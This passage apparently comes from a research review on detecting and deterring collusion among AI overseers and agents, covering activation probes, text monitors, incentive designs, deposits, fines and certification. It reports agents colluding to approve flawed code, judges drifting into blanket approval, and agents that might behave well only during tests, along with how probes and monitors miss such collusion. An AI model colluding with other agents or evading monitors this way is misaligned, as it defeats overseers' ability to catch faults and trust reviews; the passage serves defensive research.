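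The probes did less well on tasks such as sabotaged code review and stock manipulation. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of non-collusive runs, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusive runs. If 100 of 10,000 groups were colluding, it would raise 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The best method also varied between models and tasks, so a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

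### What had the probes learned to recognise?

Every colluder in that benchmark had been instructed to collude, and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tests this with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews that include honest agents resembling colluders. Some used a private channel for honest coordination, and some openly stated a preference for the colluders' option. Others, the refusers, received the full instruction to collude plus a note that they had declined.

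The table shows how well three probes separated colluders from refusers on the committee task, with and without the instruction and private messages in the text the model processed.

| How the researchers trained the probe | AUROC with the instruction | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against ordinary honest agents, as in the Oxford work | 0.46 | not given |
| Refusers and other look-alikes added as honest examples | 1.00 | 0.61 |
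| Agents that chose freely, under one prompt, to join or refuse | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The probe, as originally trained, couldn't distinguish agents that colluded from agents that had refused. Adding agents that refused to its training data seemed to solve the problem, but most of the improvement disappeared when the instruction was removed. On code review, where colluders try to get a flawed change approved, the improved probe's score also fell from 1.00 to 0.75 without the instruction. Removing the instruction also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop.

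The third probe couldn't rely on the instruction, because every example in its training data had the same one. Its score of 0.73 is evidence that activations contain some information about the decision itself. The probe was still a weak alarm, since even its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

Mohsin and Rahman identify another problem with earlier evaluations. If researchers score a discussion after the vote, they can detect collusion from the outcome alone. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A developer who probes a judge after it has approved a planted fault would face the same problem, since the verdict already shows the failure.

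Comparisons with monitors that read only the conversation are also a problem. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Even the best possible reader of the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts, so the text monitors did poorly mostly because the public record contained little evidence of collusion.

### Collusion that nobody instructed

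Joint training would change an overseer's weights rather than its instructions. Mohsin and Rahman tested a closer case by training a collusive goal into some agents' weights and giving every agent the same honest prompt. The probe trained with look-alikes separated these agents from others trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its original threshold it wrongly flagged 21% of the groups trained on honest replies. The probe trained on free choices flagged none of those groups, but it flagged only 14% of the collusive ones.

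This shows that a probe can work even when there is no instruction for it to pick up. It doesn't show that a probe can detect tacit collusion, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to have the goal, using replies from agents that had been colluding. They also can't rule out that the probes responded to some other effect of training on those replies.

The most relevant test uses the checking game that Cahyono adapted, in which agents accept each other's work without being able to verify it. Rose and colleagues ran 480 rounds, and at least one agent accepted work this way in 229 of them. Three of their five detection methods scored at chance (0.50). The similarity measure scored 0.64, and a classifier that combined all the agents' activations scored 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on other runs of the game.

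The two teams examined different text, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether the agents put this behaviour into words. Claude Sonnet 5 found collusive reasoning in the agents' justifications and reflections in only 2 of the 229 rounds. In the other runs, a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the agents' messages to each other. Checking only one kind of text could miss an agreement recorded in the other. Rose and colleagues also say that the agents may just have shown poor judgement, so a probe trained to recognise deception might have had no deception to detect.

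A probe for faults might therefore be more useful than a probe for collusion when overseers collude tacitly. A developer could train the probe on code with known bugs, then check whether a judge's activations indicate a bug in changes that the judge approves. If they do, the approval probably isn't due to a blind spot. If they don't, the judge may have a blind spot, or training may have taught it to stop looking for bugs.

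## Which deterrents and institutional rules reduce collusion?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could lose the client. An overseer with a shared reward is in a similar position, because reporting a fault lowers its reward. A randomised trial that changed these auditors' incentives provides some of the best evidence on how to make overseers report honestly.

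### Auditors who no longer depend on the factory

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, put about half of 473 factories under new auditing rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories under the old rules paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, in most cases less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the randomly assigned auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

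Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting better auditors.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall was 0.11 standard deviations.

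The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

Most of the package has an AI counterpart. Paying auditors from a central fund corresponds to rewarding a judge independently of the proposer's success. Random assignment would stop a proposer from picking a lenient judge or resubmitting its work until one accepts it. A developer can repeat some of the checks by running the code or planting faults, and can base the judge's reward on the results. The higher fee roughly corresponds to giving a judge enough computation to run the tests.

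The colleges repeated only one measurement in five, while the agreement game described earlier required audits of more than a third of all cases. The overseers in that game still earned a reward for agreeing, whereas the new rules in Gujarat removed the reward for a favourable report. But human auditors can change their reports as soon as their pay changes, while an AI judge that training has made lenient may need further training before its verdicts change.

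### Paying the first agent to confess

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups: penalties, rewards for reporting, monitoring, market design, and governance rules such as staff rotation. They suggest an AI version of each, but few of the AI versions have been tested.

Leniency programmes reduce or cancel the penalty for the first cartel member to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. MAN revealed a European cartel of truck makers and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members paid €2.93 billion between them.

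Rewarding confession only works if confessing is worth more than continuing to collude. In the agreement game, blanket approval earns each overseer 0.32 points more per case than honest checking. An overseer that expects to review another 1,000 cases would lose 320 points if its confession led the developer to enforce honest checking, so the reward for confessing, including any penalty avoided, has to exceed 320 points. Idowu and colleagues warn that if the reward is too generous, agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect it.

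To confess, the agent also has to recognise that it is colluding. A judge that has drifted into approving everything may have nothing to confess, because nothing in its reasoning or activations corresponds to a conspiracy. Developers can also easily copy or reset an agent, which weakens penalties. An agent that keeps no record of past penalties in its memory or weights has no reason to avoid new ones.

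Idowu and colleagues describe a rule by Banerjee that doesn't require a confession. It guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, if the others retaliate. The seller doesn't have to understand that it was colluding. A developer could similarly compensate an overseer for the 0.26 per case it loses when it starts checking honestly while its partner approves everything. But the developer would have to verify the rejections, or the overseer could collect the compensation by rejecting sound work, so it would be simpler to stop rewarding agreement.

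### Deposits that colluders can lose

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a form of leniency on language-model agents. Ten agents chose tasks from a shared pool, each worth 100. The researchers picked two to five of the agents to form a colluding group, which could keep tasks from the others or block their way. Every agent paid a deposit at the start. The first member to report the group with valid evidence, before the group did any harm, received the other members' deposits. A false report cost the reporter a second deposit.

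With no deposit at stake, every agent in these groups colluded. With a deposit of 1,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding entirely, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded in 63% of cases and needed a deposit of 2,000 to stop. DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose to 85% when the other members could identify the reporter.

Penalties without a reward for reporting were less effective. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised GPT-5.4's collusion rate from 53% to 67%. DeepSeek's rate rose again at very high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. A simple comparison of costs and benefits can't explain this increase.

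These agents knew about the group they could report, so the experiment provides little evidence about tacit collusion. The scheme also relies on a manager who can confirm a report by watching whether the accused agents do what the reporting agent said they would. In code review, the developer could plant a fault and see whether the judge approves it, but a developer who can do this doesn't need to wait for a report.

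### Written bans and enforced rules

Telling agents not to collude is much easier than penalising them for it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared the two approaches in a market where two language-model sellers decide how much of each of two products to make. The sellers can collude by each taking over one product.

In one condition, the prompt prohibited collusion. In another, a program tracked market shares and how far each seller specialised. It first issued warnings, then fined sellers 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend them. It could also reduce penalties for sellers whose behaviour improved. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of three models.

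| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings.

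The drop in collusion scores under enforcement may overstate the benefit, because the program penalised sellers on the same two measures that determined those scores. Sellers could have learned to keep those measures low while coordinating in some other way. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for when penalties should deter a seller that cares only about profit:

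chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

If colluding adds 100 to a round's profit and leads to a penalty one time in four, the penalty has to be at least 400 to offset the gain on average. The audit threshold for overseers can be calculated the same way.

Fines had little effect in another experiment, possibly because they were small. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acting as a "Warden" fined two sellers that set prices in the market Calvano and colleagues used. The profit index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, far below those in *Institutional AI*, although the two experiments also used different models and markets. The points penalty in Cahyono's checking game was also too small to make joint acceptance unprofitable when most of the work was correct.

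### One participant that doesn't join in

A newcomer can also break up coordination. Idowu and colleagues give the example of three French mobile operators that avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth operator entered the market in 2012.

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove how much difference one independent seller can make. In their model, N sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest wins all the customers. The sellers start in an equilibrium that can keep the price as high as 1, and then one of them switches to a no-regret strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would.

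Because the sellers started in an equilibrium, this seller can't gain by switching. If its profit was at or below the median, it was earning only a small share of the market, and it must still earn little afterwards. But a no-regret seller would earn a lot if prices stayed high, because it could undercut the others. Prices therefore have to fall. The highest price that can survive is roughly

(1 + ln N) / N,

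which is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred.

The price can still stay close to 1 if the seller that switches has the highest profit. It can also stay there, however many sellers there are, if the others adapt to the independent seller instead of keeping their old strategies. Language models that read the record of earlier rounds can adapt in this way.

Suppose a developer adds an independent overseer, rewarded only for accuracy, to a panel and lets any single member reject a change. If this overseer is right 80% of the time, it catches 80% of the faults even if every other member approves everything. But it may not make the others more honest, because in the agreement game an honest partner makes checking worthwhile only if at least 20% of the work is faulty.

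### Testing agents before they are allowed to decide

*Collusion Risks* proposes requiring AI agents to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect markets. It bases this on experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers told two sellers to maximise profit, the average price was 1.67, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Telling them to avoid collusion as well raised the price to 1.90, even though the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4.

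The researchers had more success with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. They found the pattern by comparing moments that led to more collusion with moments that led to less. Steering towards competition lowered the price to 1.49 and the profit index to 0.01, while steering the other way raised the index to 0.78. Meanwhile, another model's estimate of the probability that the sellers' reasoning showed collusion stayed between 32% and 34%.

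The paper concludes that tests should measure prices and profits and ignore stated reasoning. This goes a little too far, because steering is an artificial intervention. Explicit instructions to collude did noticeably change the sellers' reasoning.

Under the proposal, testers would keep the tests private and replace them often. They would pair each agent with copies of itself and with agents known to collude or compete. To pass, an agent would have to set prices near the competitive level. Low profits would not be enough, since they can also come from charging too much. The certificate would apply only to a fixed prompt, and further training would void it.

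The main objection is that a test may not predict how agents behave in use. Test markets are much simpler than real ones, and an agent that recognises a test could compete during it and collude afterwards. The paper compares this to Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. It suggests checking the model's activations for signs that it recognises a test, but gives no evidence that this would work for collusion.

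Certifying overseers would be easier in one respect, because testers who plant faults know the correct answers, while nobody knows the exact competitive price in a real market. But agents can change after they pass. Cahyono's pairs began breaking their rule only after they had seen what earned points, so a test of new agents would have missed the violations. Developers would have to repeat the tests on overseers that have been working together for some time.

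### Which measures have evidence from overseers?

The table shows whether each measure changes the agents' incentives, the information available, or the membership of the group.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pay and accuracy bonuses | Incentives | Human auditors |
| Random assignment | Membership | Human auditors |
| Unannounced re-checks | Information and incentives | Human auditors |
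| Leniency | Incentives and information | Human cartels |
| Deposits with rewards for reporting | Incentives and information | AI agents sharing tasks |
| Written bans | Instructions only | AI sellers |
| Fines and suspensions | Incentives and membership | AI sellers |
| Small points penalties | Incentives | AI agents that check each other |
| Replacing one agent | Membership | AI agents that check each other, AI sellers |
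| One independent participant | Membership | A mathematical model of sellers |
| Opposed rewards | Incentives | AI critics |
| Certification | Membership and information | No direct test |

Of the three measures with evidence from AI overseers, only opposed rewards helped fairly consistently, but they also taught critics to exaggerate. In Cahyono's study, replacing one of the agents often failed to reduce collusion while the reward for it remained.

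The Gujarat package is a good candidate for the next test. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, but a developer can give AI judges thousands of code changes with planted faults. Some judges could get a flat reward and others a reward for agreement, and each reward could be tested with and without random assignment and re-checks. The false acceptance rate in each group would show which parts are worth keeping.
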